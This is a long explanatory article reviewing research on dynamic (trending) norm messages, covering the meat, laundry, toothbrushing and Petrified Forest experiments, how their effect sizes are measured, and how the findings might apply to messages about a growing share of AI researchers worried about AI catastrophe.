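# Dynamic norm messages about a growing share of AI experts worried about AI

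## What a dynamic norm message says and why it was devised

A dynamic norm message is a statement that a behaviour or belief is becoming more common, or less common, in some group. Campaigners and researchers use such messages in the hope that the audience will follow the change. The counterpart is a static norm message, which gives only the share of people who do or believe the thing now. The two can differ by a few words:

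> Static: 38% of AI researchers worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.
>
> Dynamic: *In the last five years,* 38% of AI researchers *have started to* worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The messages give the same group, figure and belief, and differ only in the eight words in italics. The 38% is based on a real survey, though one whose questions were about probabilities and never used the word "worry". The five-year rise is made up for the example.

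The term comes from the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton, then both at Stanford University. In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (2017) they defined dynamic norms as "information about how other people's behavior is changing over time". Their main subject was meat. According to WARC, a marketing trade publication, some participants read that "30% of Americans make an effort to limit their meat consumption", while others read the same claim with the phrases "in the last five years" and "have now started to" worked in, a change that doubled the share of meatless orders at a campus café. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University whose team was running similar experiments at the same time, uses the name "trending norm" for the same idea in Katy Milkman's interview *Can a Small but Growing Trend Change Your Mind?*

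### The trouble with a true minority figure

Both kinds of message build on a distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. People follow a descriptive norm because they treat the crowd's behaviour as evidence: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." They follow an injunctive norm because they expect approval if they comply and disapproval if they don't. According to the theory, people are guided by whichever norm has their attention at the time. Both sentences about AI researchers are descriptive. An injunctive version would be "Most AI researchers think their colleagues should take the risk of catastrophe seriously."

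The two types can conflict, and public officials often cause this by accident. When they try to stop a bad habit by lamenting how common it is, they also tell people that many others do it. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested this at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month and the park reported the losses on its own signs. Over five weekends, the researchers placed one of four signs at the start of each of three paths, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along the path, and returned two hours later to count how many were missing. The experiment included 2,655 visitors.

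| Wording on the sign | Type of norm | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive, theft is common | 7.92% (19 of 240) |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Descriptive, theft is rare | 5.00% (15 of 300) |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive, worded positively | 5.33% (16 of 300) |
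| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive, worded negatively | 1.67% (5 of 300) |

Theft was highest where visitors read that many others had stolen. Cialdini and colleagues write that this kind of message was "most likely to increase theft", but every path had a sign, so nobody knows how much wood people would have taken without one. The "many past visitors" sign did worse than the other three combined (7.92% against 4.00%), a gap that chance would produce about once in 80 tries. But it did worse than the other descriptive sign by only a handful of pieces, which could easily be luck (p = .17). The tests also treat each piece as a separate decision, although one visitor may have taken several. The firmest result is the success of the plain "please don't" sign.

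The Petrified Forest could have discouraged theft by telling visitors the truth, which was that fewer than 5% of them took any wood. Someone who wants Americans to eat less meat has no such fact to use, because only about 3% of them identify as vegetarian (Simmons, 2020). Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford's business school who later ran experiments with Sparkman, pointed out that a static norm helps an honest campaigner only where the majority already behaves as hoped. *How social norms are often a barrier to addressing climate change* (Sparkman, Howe and Walton, 2020) makes a similar point about both driving and eating meat. The current norm is itself the obstacle, and reporting it accurately may strengthen it.

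A static norm with a figure below half describes a minority. Anyone who reads that 38% of AI researchers worry about catastrophe can work out that 62% do not, so a campaigner who meant the figure to alarm people may end up reassuring them. In the Milkman interview, Cialdini gives the example that people told that 5% of those around them go to the gym become less likely to go themselves, while people told that the share has risen from 5% to 20% start to expect a majority. A dynamic message lets the audience conform to the direction of change instead, without hiding or inflating the current number.

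### The parts of a trend message

Researchers have worded these messages in very different ways. Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff (2026), in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, pooled 79 studies of environmental behaviour and broke the messages down into five elements: the reference group, the behaviour, and the direction, subject and strength of the change. The subject is what the wording presents as changing, either people ("researchers have started to worry") or the behaviour ("worry is spreading"). For a claim about AI experts, it also helps to ask whether the message says how many experts are worried now.

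| Part | In the dynamic AI sentence | What a writer could put instead |
|---|---|---|
| Who is changing | "AI researchers" | "Employees of AI companies"; "experts" |
| What they do or believe | "worry that AI could cause a catastrophe" | "want AI development to slow down" |
| Direction | "have started to" | "have stopped"; "fewer now dismiss the risk" |
| Rate and period | "38%", "in the last five years" | "ten points in a year"; "more and more" |
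| Current level | Not given separately | "38%, up from 28%" |

The last row contains an ambiguity carried over from the original sentence about meat. Read literally, the 38% in the dynamic version is the share of researchers who *began* to worry during those five years, excluding anyone who was already worried. In the static version, 38% is the total share who worry. Both sentences can therefore be exactly true only if no one who worries today was already worried five years ago. Most readers probably don't read the words that closely, but a writer who wants the message to be accurate has to.

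A message can avoid this problem by stating both the earlier and the current level. Chad Mortensen, who worked with Cialdini on trending norms, describes such a message in *Following growing crowd toward environmental sustainability* (Society for Personality and Social Psychology). It reported that 47% of students at a university were conserving water, up from 36% a year earlier. A message can also pair a trend with a majority, as in a laundry-room sign quoted by Stanford News (2017) that began "Stanford Residents Are Changing: Now Most Use Full Loads". Or it can leave out the numbers, as in "more and more AI experts are worried". That version is the easiest to write and the hardest to prove wrong, since even a rise from 2% to 3% would make it true.

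Cialdini sets a stricter standard, advising Milkman always to have three data points, because two show only a change, and a change can reverse. His example is mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, with rates of 30% early on, 50% midway and 65% by the end.

### Who counts as worried, and who counts as an expert

The behaviour is fairly clear in the case of meat, but "worried about AI" is much vaguer, as a single survey can show. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire for published AI researchers. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those contacted.

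One meaning of "worried" is giving catastrophe some minimum probability. Assuming that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents divided 100% probability among possible outcomes for humanity. An "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, got at least a 5% chance from 57.8% of respondents, at least 10% from 38%, and at least 25% from about one in ten. The share counted as worried therefore depends on the threshold. Someone can also be worried in this sense and still be optimistic. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

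Worry can also mean that catastrophe is high on someone's list of concerns. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and respondents could rate as many highly as they liked. 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 71% did for worsening economic inequality. Ananya Karanam describes a survey by a team at University College London that instead made respondents choose, with an open question asking over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. That doesn't contradict the 38%, because a person can think extinction has a one in ten chance and still worry more about deepfakes. But a campaigner and a sceptic could each quote an accurate figure for "AI researchers worried about extinction", and the two figures would differ more than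 tenfold.

Researchers who see a real chance of disaster may support different policies. Some may want to slow AI progress, while others may want more safety work at full speed because the hoped-for benefits are also large. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34.7% of ESPAI respondents chose a slower pace, 38.4% chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

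This matters more for a trend than for a single figure, because both ends of a trend must measure the same thing. Someone could take 38% from the 10% threshold as the "before" and 57.8% from the 5% threshold as the "after" and announce a 20-point rise in concern, even though both figures came from the same people on the same day.

The definition of "AI expert" varies just as much. For ESPAI it means someone who published in the previous year at one of six leading venues, up from two venues in the 2022 round. The London team included people in industry, academia and government. The definition can change the result, because concern varies with knowledge of the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. A survey of safety specialists should therefore find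 more worry than a survey of the whole field, and a sample that included more specialists one year than the last would show a rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Quoting individual experts settles little, because prominent AI researchers disagree widely. The same paper cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in building AI, with no known skill at forecasting.

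### Measuring the size of an effect

Experiments on these messages report their results in three main units. The simplest is the percentage point, the difference between two percentages. At the Petrified Forest, theft was 5.33% with the positively worded plea and 1.67% with the negatively worded one, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. The same gap is a 69% reduction, which sounds much bigger, so it helps to check which figure a report uses.

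When people answer on a scale, researchers usually report d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If those who read a trend message average 4.30 and those who read nothing average 4.15, then d = 0.15 / 1.5 = 0.10. A randomly chosen reader of the message would then be more worried than a randomly chosen non-reader about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

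The third unit is r, a correlation that runs from -1 to 1. A researcher calculates it for an experiment by coding the comparison group as 0 and the message group as 1, then correlating that code with the answers. With two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so for small effects r is about half of d, and the d of 0.10 above becomes an r of 0.05. Readers who miss the conversion can mistake two reports of the same effect for a disagreement. Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues put the overall effect of dynamic norms on environmental behaviour at r = .03 to .10, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.06 to 0.20. If half of an audience would have agreed with a statement without the message, and opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would raise agreement to between 52% and 58%.

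## The first experiments on dynamic norms

The Stanford and Arizona State teams developed their trend messages independently. Neel, Cialdini and colleagues presented the Arizona State work, *Upward Trends*, at a conference in February 2013 as a way to make rare behaviours more common. Sparkman and Walton, the Stanford team, published first, reporting five experiments in 2017: three online studies about meat, one test in a café and one in student laundry rooms. The Arizona State group published *Trending Norms*, with Chad Mortensen as lead author, in 2019.

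These experiments all compare people who read a trend message with people who read a static one. This shows which wording works better, but not why. If the trend message works better, the trend may have encouraged people, or the static figure may have discouraged them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a third group that reads neither message, called a no-norm control.

### Interest in eating less meat

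Sparkman and Walton ran their first three experiments online. Participants read either the static or the trend version of the statement quoted earlier about 30% of Americans, then rated "How interested are you in eating less meat?" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The trend groups scored 0.60 to 0.78 points higher than the static groups, according to *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (Aldoh, Sparks and Harris, 2021). Aldoh, Sparks and Harris later repeated the design in Britain and found no difference.

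Whether a difference of 0.60 to 0.78 points is large depends on how much people's answers vary. In the British replication, the standard deviation was about 1.8 points. If the American answers varied as much, the original effects come to a d of roughly 0.33 to 0.43. A randomly chosen reader of the trend message would then be more interested in eating less meat than a randomly chosen reader of the static one about 60% of the time. That is a lot for a few extra words, and well above the d of 0.06 to 0.20 that Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues later estimated for environmental behaviour in general.

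After reading the statement, participants also answered an open question, "Why do you think this is?", which the researchers included to make people engage with the text. Someone who has to explain why Americans have started to eat less meat will probably think of reasons to eat less meat, such as health or the climate. So the experiments tested a trend message together with a small exercise in explaining it, whereas someone who walks past a poster only sees the message.

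Sparkman and Walton then added a control group that read no norm. *Why should I when no one else does?* (Schorn, 2024), a review of 54 studies of messages about minority behaviour, reports that this group's interest was between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Reading about the trend may therefore have raised interest slightly and reading the static figure may have lowered it, with each effect too small to detect on its own.

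Failing to find an effect of this kind is weak evidence against it, because small effects take large samples to detect. If the control group were exactly halfway between the other two, it would be about 0.17 to 0.22 standard deviations from each. An experiment would need between 330 and 570 people in every group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. Sparkman and Walton's entire café experiment had fewer than 330 people.

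Experiment 3 tested whether it matters if the trend looks likely to continue. One group got a trend message that suggested future growth, another got a trend message that didn't, and a third got a static message. Schorn reports that interest was higher in the growth group than in the other trend group. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024) report in *Shifting norms, static behaviour* that interest was also higher in the growth group than in the static group.

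The comparison between the two trend groups is more informative, because the growth and static groups differed in the type of picture as well as in the trend. Sparkman and Walton illustrated the trend with line graphs and the static norm with a pie chart. Aldoh and colleagues also point out that the pie chart shows how many people do something now but not that the number is stable. A reader could still assume the number was growing.

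Experiments 2 and 3 also measured possible explanations for the effect, including whether participants expected people to eat less meat in the future. In all three experiments, though, participants only rated their interest in eating less meat, moments after reading the message. People can be quite interested in eating less meat without doing so.

### Lunch at a Stanford café

Experiment 4 dealt with that problem by recording what people bought. The participants were 304 people, mostly faculty, staff and graduate students, waiting in line at a café on Stanford's campus. They filled in a short survey that contained one of three statements, then received a $5 voucher for the café. The voucher let the researchers track orders without the participants knowing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior*. Walton told Stanford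 News that the researchers never asked anyone to eat less meat, and they didn't mention any benefits of doing so.

The static and trend statements used the same 30% figure as the online experiments. Published accounts differ on the wording. Science News' *Eating meat is the Western norm. But norms can change* has "over the last five years" in the trend version, while the Association for Psychological Science's account has only "have started to". A longer version on the Plant Yourself podcast's website also includes "both nationally and here at Stanford" and has 3 in 10 people who "have changed their behavior". If that version is right, the diners read partly about their own colleagues, which should make the norm more persuasive than one about Americans in general.

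Cialdini told Milkman a simpler version of the story, in which a sign reported the share of people who eat meatless meals at that cafeteria. The actual statements were about making an effort to limit meat, which is vaguer and allows for many lunches with meat. Ordering a vegetarian meal was therefore related to the norm but more specific than it.

The control group read that people are starting to limit the time they spend on Facebook. This message also described a trend, which makes it a better comparison than no message. If news of people improving any habit led diners to order more meatless lunches, the Facebook group should have ordered more too, but it didn't. Roughly 20% of that group chose a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of the static group and 34% of the trend group.

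The table below gives the differences with 95% intervals, the ranges of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals are based on the assumptions that the 304 people split evenly, about 101 in each group, and that exactly 20 members of the Facebook group ordered a meatless lunch.

| Comparison | Difference in meatless lunches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trend against static | 17 points more | 5 to 29 points more |
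| Trend against Facebook | 14 points more | 2 to 26 points more |
| Static against Facebook | 3 points fewer | 14 points fewer to 8 points more |

The first comparison is fairly strong evidence that the trend message worked better. If the two messages worked equally well, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 170 tries. The size of the effect is much less certain. The trend message doubled meatless orders in this sample, which is the figure news coverage usually reports, but the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to 3.3. The numbers of people are also small, since 34% and 17% represent only about 34 and 17 lunches.

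The second comparison, between the trend message and a message on an unrelated topic, is less certain. With 20 meatless lunches in the Facebook group, p is about .03, below the usual cutoff of .05. With 22, which would still be "roughly 20 percent", p rises to .06 and the difference is no longer significant.

Still, this is probably the strongest of the five experiments. It measured real behaviour, people didn't know anyone was recording it, and the control group rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Its main limitation is that it covered only one meal, bought with someone else's money minutes after the message, and diners who chose a meatless lunch may have eaten meat at dinner.

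### Laundry during a drought

In the meat experiments, the static figure worked against the campaigner because 30% is a minority. Experiment 5 tested the opposite case, in which most people already do what the campaigner wants. It took place in three Stanford residences that housed 1,200 graduate students, during a summer of drought in California.

The researchers monitored the ten washing machines in each residence for three weeks and then assigned each building to a different condition. One building got a sign with the static norm, "Most Stanford Residents Use Full Loads". Another got a sign with the trend version quoted earlier, that residents were changing and most now used full loads. Both signs also included a request for students to help Stanford conserve water, and the machines in both buildings got stickers marking a full load. The third building got no sign or stickers.

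Students in the trend building used 28% less water than those in the control building. The Association for Psychological Science describes this as nearly three times the reduction in the static building, which implies a reduction of about 10% there. The static message described a majority, so it should have reduced water use on its own, and it seems to have done so. Mentioning the trend appeared to reduce use further.

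This experiment is limited because each sign was in only one building. When researchers assign individuals at random, as in a medical trial, differences between people tend to average out. Sparkman and Walton found, for instance, that women and liberals were more interested in eating less meat than men and conservatives were, but random assignment spreads such people across the groups. Differences between three buildings can't average out in this way, so anything peculiar to the trend building gets mixed up with the effect of its sign.

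With three weeks of earlier readings, the researchers can correct for a building that always uses more water, perhaps because more families live there. But they can't correct for something that happens to one building at the same time as the sign goes up. A few machines might break, or a group of students might move out for the summer, and water use would fall regardless of the sign.

An experiment with only three buildings can prove little. If the signs did nothing and water use drifted in each building, the buildings would still rank in the predicted order (trend lowest, static next, control highest) one time in six, because there are six possible orders. An analysis that treats buildings as the unit therefore can't get p below about .17, however large the differences are.

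An analysis that treats the 1,200 students as independent would give a far smaller p-value, but it would be misleading, because students in one building share machines, neighbours and events. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between groups instead of within them. With 400 students per building and a ρ of just 0.01, the divisor is about 5, so the 1,200 students provide as much information as 240 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.05, they provide as much as 57. The value of ρ can't be estimated from one building per sign, because the effect of the building can't be separated from the effect of the sign.

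Another problem is that the control building had no stickers, so the 28% reduction combines the effects of a sign, a plea and a sticker that showed people what a full load looks like. Only the difference between the two buildings with signs isolates the effect of the trend wording. A better design would have used several buildings for each sign, or moved the signs between buildings every few weeks. Sparkman and Walton describe this experiment modestly in their abstract, as "a natural comparison".

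The laundry experiment is still suggestive for campaigners because, unlike the meat experiments, it covers a norm that already has a majority. Most AI researchers already think, for example, that AI safety research deserves a higher priority. A static message is the obvious choice for such a view, and the laundry result tentatively suggests that adding a true trend could make the message stronger.

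### Toothbrushing and volunteering at another laboratory

Mortensen and his colleagues tested trend messages on different behaviours. In their first experiment, which Mortensen recounts for the psychology society SPSP, some students read the message described earlier, that 47% of students at their university were conserving water, up from 36% a year before. Others read only the 47%. Cialdini, one of the co-authors, described a third group to Milkman, which read an article about water conservation with no numbers in it. (Other details vary slightly between accounts. Cialdini and Schorn both give the figures as 48% and 37%, and in Cialdini's version the earlier figure is three years old.)

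The students then went to another room for what they thought was a separate study about toothpaste. They picked a toothpaste and brushed their teeth while the experimenter was out of the room, and a meter hidden below the sink measured how much water they used. The trend group used 0.34 gallons on average, 31% less than the static group's 0.49.

Disguising the experiment's purpose was a strength. The students were alone and believed they were rating toothpaste, so they had little reason to change their behavior to impress the researchers. A participant who reads about saving water and then sees a researcher watching the tap can guess what the experiment is about.

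The wording in Mortensen's experiment also avoids the ambiguity of "have started to" in the meat messages. If readers took the 30% to exclude people who were already limiting their meat, the trend message might have worked just by making the behaviour seem more common today. Sparkman and Walton were aware of this and asked participants to estimate the current share. In Mortensen's experiment, both groups read the same current figure and only one also read the earlier figure, so any difference between the groups must come from reading about the change.

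On the other hand, 47% is so close to a majority that a student could easily read it as "about half", which is much milder bad news than 30%. If lower static figures discourage people more, a static message citing 30% would have done worse than the one in this experiment.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to volunteer for an environmental organisation. Beforehand, some had read that donating money to it was uncommon (the static group), some had read that it was uncommon but on the rise (the trend group), and some had read neither. About 47% of the trend group volunteered, compared with about 37% of the static group, and the trend group also offered more time. As in the café, the norm didn't quite match the request, since people read about donating money but were asked to give time. The trend therefore seems to have made the cause more attractive in general instead of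 prompting people to copy one particular act.

Mortensen adds that the group ran several other experiments and that the effects replicated overall. Between them, Mortensen's group and Sparkman and Walton, unaware of each other's work, found that messages about a trend worked better than messages with a static figure for meat, water and volunteering. Results from two laboratories are better evidence than results from one, though all of these came from the people who proposed the idea.

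### Whether the minority figures did harm

Arguments for trend messages usually start from the claim that telling people the true figure backfires when it is a minority. At least three of these experiments tested this directly by comparing a static minority message, a trend message and a control. The groups ranked in the same order each time.

| Outcome | Static minority figure | Control | Trend |
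|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in eating less meat | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Meatless lunches | 17% | About 20% | 34% |
| Water used for toothbrushing | 0.49 gallons | In between | 0.34 gallons |

In every row the static group did worse than the control group, as the backfire theory predicts, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. The toothbrushing result came closest. Schorn calls it marginal, which generally means that p is between .05 and .10. Three gaps in the same direction aren't strong evidence either, because that would happen one time in four even if static figures had no effect.

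The controls also differed. The online control group read no norm, the café control group read about Facebook, and the toothbrushing control group read an article about saving water. That article might have encouraged people to save water even without any numbers. If so, that may be the only reason the static group looked worse than the control group, and the 47% figure may not have discouraged saving water.

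The first experiments don't settle whether the static message did harm or had no effect. Harm is plausible, and the café data are compatible with a drop of as much as 14 points, but also with a small benefit. The experiments do provide fairly strong evidence that a minority figure works less well than a trend.

Evidence from other studies of static figures is mixed too. Schorn concludes that messages about a minority generally don't help and sometimes backfire. One of the worst cases in the review is a field study by Berger, in which signs showed the share of customers using reusable mugs, a figure that Berger updated weekly. Mug use fell from 21.3% to 5.5% where the sign started at 22%, but rose from 40.9% to 71.1% where it started at 41%. Because of the weekly updates, though, customers could see a trend as well as the current figure, and the first group may have been reacting to a decline.

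However, in an experiment by Demarque and colleagues, also covered by Schorn, shoppers who read that 9% of people had bought ecological products bought more of them than shoppers who read nothing. A second experiment, with business students, did not replicate this result. Demarque and colleagues suspect that the first group cared more about the environment, so any reminder of it was enough to make them buy more. This matters for a figure such as "38% of AI researchers worry that AI could cause a catastrophe", because someone who had assumed that hardly any researchers worry might find 38% alarming, even though it is a minority.

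In the café, the trend message beat the static one by 17 points, with the control group in between, about 14 points below the trend group. The 17-point difference is the relevant one for a campaigner who has already decided to cite a figure and only wants to know how to word it. Someone deciding whether to mention the norm at all needs the comparison with the control group, and that 14-point difference is much less certain. The choice of comparison matters more in the online experiments, where the trend group wasn't significantly more interested than people who had read no norm.

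Sparkman and Walton's first three experiments measured interest, and their other two measured behaviour, as did both of Mortensen's. None measured intentions, such as a plan to eat less meat over the next year, and apart from the three-week laundry experiment, none followed people for longer than a single session or meal. All of them concerned things that participants could do themselves. None tested whether people who read that a growing number of others had come to believe something would then believe it too, which is the effect that a message about worried AI researchers is meant to have.

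## Why hearing about a trend might change minds

Whether results about lunches and laundry carry over to beliefs about AI depends on why the trend messages worked. If diners wanted to eat the way they expected people to eat in ten years, a trend message could work for anything that people expect to become normal. If the messages instead convinced diners that cutting down on meat is easier than they had thought, a similar message may do little to change a belief, since believing something takes no willpower.

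*Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a post in the newsletter Regression to the Meat, quotes two explanations that Sparkman and Walton proposed in 2017. The first is preconformity, or adapting now to a norm that one expects to prevail later. The second is that people reconsider the barriers they saw to changing, and may come to see a change as "more important, more possible, or more appropriate than they had thought". Sparkman and Walton measured perceived importance in their meat experiments and studied the other barriers in later work.

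### Conforming to an expected future

In preconformity, a reader learns that a behaviour has spread, assumes it will keep spreading, pictures a future in which it is normal, and acts partly as if that future had arrived. In Pacific Standard's *Can the Psychological Technique of ‘Pre-Conformity’ Help Change Our Harmful Behaviors?*, Sparkman described it as "people conforming to how they envision the future will be". Cialdini told Milkman that a trend puts a "future majority" on the campaigner's side. People have seen behaviours become normal this way before. Sparkman's examples for Stanford News include seat belts, which were once a nuisance and are now standard.

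Sparkman and Walton measured this expectation with one question, answered from 1 to 7, about how far people thought many others would try to eat less meat in the foreseeable future. The trend message raised the answers by about 0.40 points compared with the static message, according to the benchmark that Aldoh, Sparks and Harris took from the original study for their British replication. In that replication, *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice*, they found a gap of 0.11 points (4.35 against 4.24), with a 95% interval from -0.09 to 0.31, which rules out an effect as large as the original but not a smaller one.

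The British participants may have had little to learn from a message about the trend, since 84% of them expected meat consumption to fall over the next five years, and in a pilot survey 63% had already heard that it was falling. A trend message can't create an expectation that its audience already has. The same could happen with AI if people who follow the news already assume that more and more researchers are worried.

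Preconformity would also require readers to believe that worry will keep growing. If concern rose after one alarming product launch, they might see it as a fad, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that researchers still don't know what psychological mechanism separates a fad from a lasting cultural shift.

Readers would then have to care about agreeing with the eventual majority. There are practical reasons to change a habit early. For example, someone who learns to cook without meat now will be better prepared if most dinner guests become vegetarian. Worrying about AI early has no such practical advantage. Readers might still take the future majority as a sign of what is true, but they would then be responding to evidence more than conforming.

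The expected majority would also be a majority of AI researchers, and most readers aren't AI researchers. *Normative messages and students’ intentions to engage in collaborative learning* (2026) argues that norms have more influence when they come from someone who represents a group the audience identifies with. A member of the public might also need to infer from "more researchers will worry" that "more people like me will worry", and the message doesn't directly support that inference.

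### Taking change as a sign of importance

A trend can also suggest that something matters. Changing a habit takes effort, so a reader who hears only that many people have done it may infer that they care about the reason for it, and then give that reason more weight. A static figure supports this inference less well, because some of the 30% who limit their meat may never have liked it much. Sparkman's doctoral dissertation, *When others change* (2018), describes this as an inference about "prescriptive norms", which are close to the injunctive norms in Cialdini's theory.

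Readers may also come up with their own arguments. Sparkman told Pacific Standard that people who hear about a trend ask themselves why it is happening, think of answers such as health or the environment, and so end up "generating arguments why you might also want to do it yourself". The open question in the online experiments would have encouraged this.

The motive that people attribute to others seems to matter. *Why are they eco-friendly?* reports experiments that varied this motive. In the second experiment, participants who read that others bought eco-friendly products because they themselves cared (an intrinsic motive) conformed more than a control group. Participants who read about extrinsic motives, such as outside pressure or reward, did not conform significantly more than the control group, and neither did those who read an injunctive norm. These messages weren't about trends, but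 the results support the idea that people are moved by the conviction they see behind a behaviour.

This explanation fits a message about AI researchers better than preconformity does, because worry already implies that something matters. Readers only have to supply the reason for the change. They should take the risk more seriously if they imagine that researchers have seen alarming results in their own laboratories, but may take it less seriously if they think that worry has become fashionable or attracts funding. A message that reports only the trend doesn't rule out either reason. It also lacks the meat message's sign of commitment, since starting to worry takes a researcher much less effort than giving up steak takes a steak lover.

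### What the mediation analyses can show

In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, Sparkman and Walton name both the expected decline in meat eating and its perceived importance to others as mediators in Experiments 2 and 3. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. To look for one, researchers estimate two numbers:

- *a* is how much the message raises the mediator, such as the expectation that people will eat less meat.
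- *b* is how much more interested people are in eating less meat for each extra point of expectation, among people who read the same message.

The indirect effect, *a* × *b*, is the part of the message's effect that appears to pass through the mediator. The rest is the direct effect.

A rough calculation shows how much preconformity could explain. The trend message raised expectations by about 0.40 points and interest by about 0.69, the middle of the range across the online experiments. In the British replication, the standard deviations were about 1.18 for expectations and 1.83 for interest. If the American answers varied as much, and expectation and interest had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5, then *b* would be between 0.47 and 0.78. The indirect effect would be 0.19 to 0.31 points, or about 27% to 45% of the total. Even a perfect correlation would give only 0.62 points. Preconformity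 may therefore have contributed to the effect, but it probably wasn't all of it. (One survey question measures an expectation imprecisely, so its real contribution could be larger than such a calculation suggests.)

A bigger problem is that *b* is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so they can say that the message changed expectations, but they did not assign the expectations at random. People who already want to eat less meat may assume that others do too, in which case their interest produces the expectation, not the reverse. Something else could also produce both, such as living in a neighbourhood full of vegan restaurants. Researchers can also mistake one mediator's effect for the other's, because a message that makes a change look likely to continue may also make it look important.

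*Maso ne, raději salát?* (Weikertová, 2022), a Czech master's thesis, reports two preregistered experiments with 227 students and 462 adults. Trend messages did not change people's preference for meatless meals overall, but they had a weak indirect effect through the perceived trend. Such an indirect effect can appear even if the messages changed nobody's taste in food, because it is the product of the message's effect on belief in the trend (*a*) and the association between that belief and liking meatless meals (*b*). The first is above zero if the message convinces people that the trend exists. The second is above zero if people who believe in the trend also tend to like meatless meals more, perhaps because their friends are vegetarians.

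The same caution applies to Chung's (2020) dissertation, *The Role of Trending Norms and Group Identity on Pro-Environmental Behaviors*, which found that perceived future norms mediated the effect of trend messages on intentions for two environmental behaviours.

Researchers have to change an expectation themselves to show that it causes interest. Experiment 3 came close by varying whether the trend message suggested future growth, and its result is better evidence for preconformity than any of the mediation results. But it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the expectation, since people may also take a growing movement more seriously.

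### Removing barriers to change

In *Witnessing Change* (2019), their second paper on the subject, Sparkman and Walton examined whether seeing others change removes the particular doubt that holds someone back. They studied several habits and one political identity, chosen because they involved different obstacles to change. Sparkman's dissertation and the pair's summary for SPSP describe the results.

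| Change that others were making | Likely obstacle | What the trend message led people to believe | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | Doubt that one can | They could quit and cope with withdrawal | Intention to quit |
| Avoiding screens late at night | It seems unimportant | The change is important | Interest in using screens less |
| Men identifying as feminists | It seems unmasculine | They have more in common with feminists | Support for legislation on equal pay |
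| Drinking fewer sugary drinks | It seems unimportant | The change matters to others | Interest in drinking fewer |

A trend can give people a more relevant comparison than a static norm does. A smoker, for example, can dismiss the fact that most people don't smoke, because most of those people never had to quit. People who have recently quit are a better comparison, since they were smokers too. Sparkman makes this point in the Association for Psychological Science article, arguing that a static norm can leave the impression that only certain types of people behave well.

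These results also rely on mediation, so they share the weakness described above. Sparkman and Walton therefore ran another experiment, varying the obstacle themselves. Participants read one of three opinion pieces about late-night screen use, which stressed either that screens are addictive, that Americans don't care about the problem, or that only "weirdos" avoid screens at night. Some participants then learned that many people were changing this habit. According to SPSP, learning this reduced whichever concern the opinion piece had raised.

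This is good evidence that people draw different conclusions from the same trend depending on what worries them, but weaker evidence that these conclusions change behaviour. News that many people are giving up late-night screens contradicts the claims that nobody cares and that only weirdos do it, so participants who accepted the news almost had to revise those beliefs. The researchers had also introduced the doubts only a few minutes earlier. A smoker who has failed to quit five times has much better grounds for doubt, and a sentence about other people may not change that.

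According to the notes for his Plant Yourself interview, Sparkman has also suggested that trend messages reassure people that their current behaviour isn't their fault, which might make them less defensive. Weikertová tested for defensiveness in the Czech experiment with adults and found that trend messages did not change how much people rationalised eating meat.

Most of these barriers have no obvious counterpart in the case of AI. Few people want to worry about AI but find that they can't, in the way that a smoker may want to quit and be unable to. The identity barrier has a closer parallel. A person might regard fear of AI as something for science fiction fans, and learning that a growing share of AI researchers feel it could make it seem respectable. But the men in the feminism experiment read about other men, while readers who aren't AI researchers would be reading about a profession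 they don't belong to. The message would therefore resemble the experiment most closely if its audience were AI researchers who are not yet worried.

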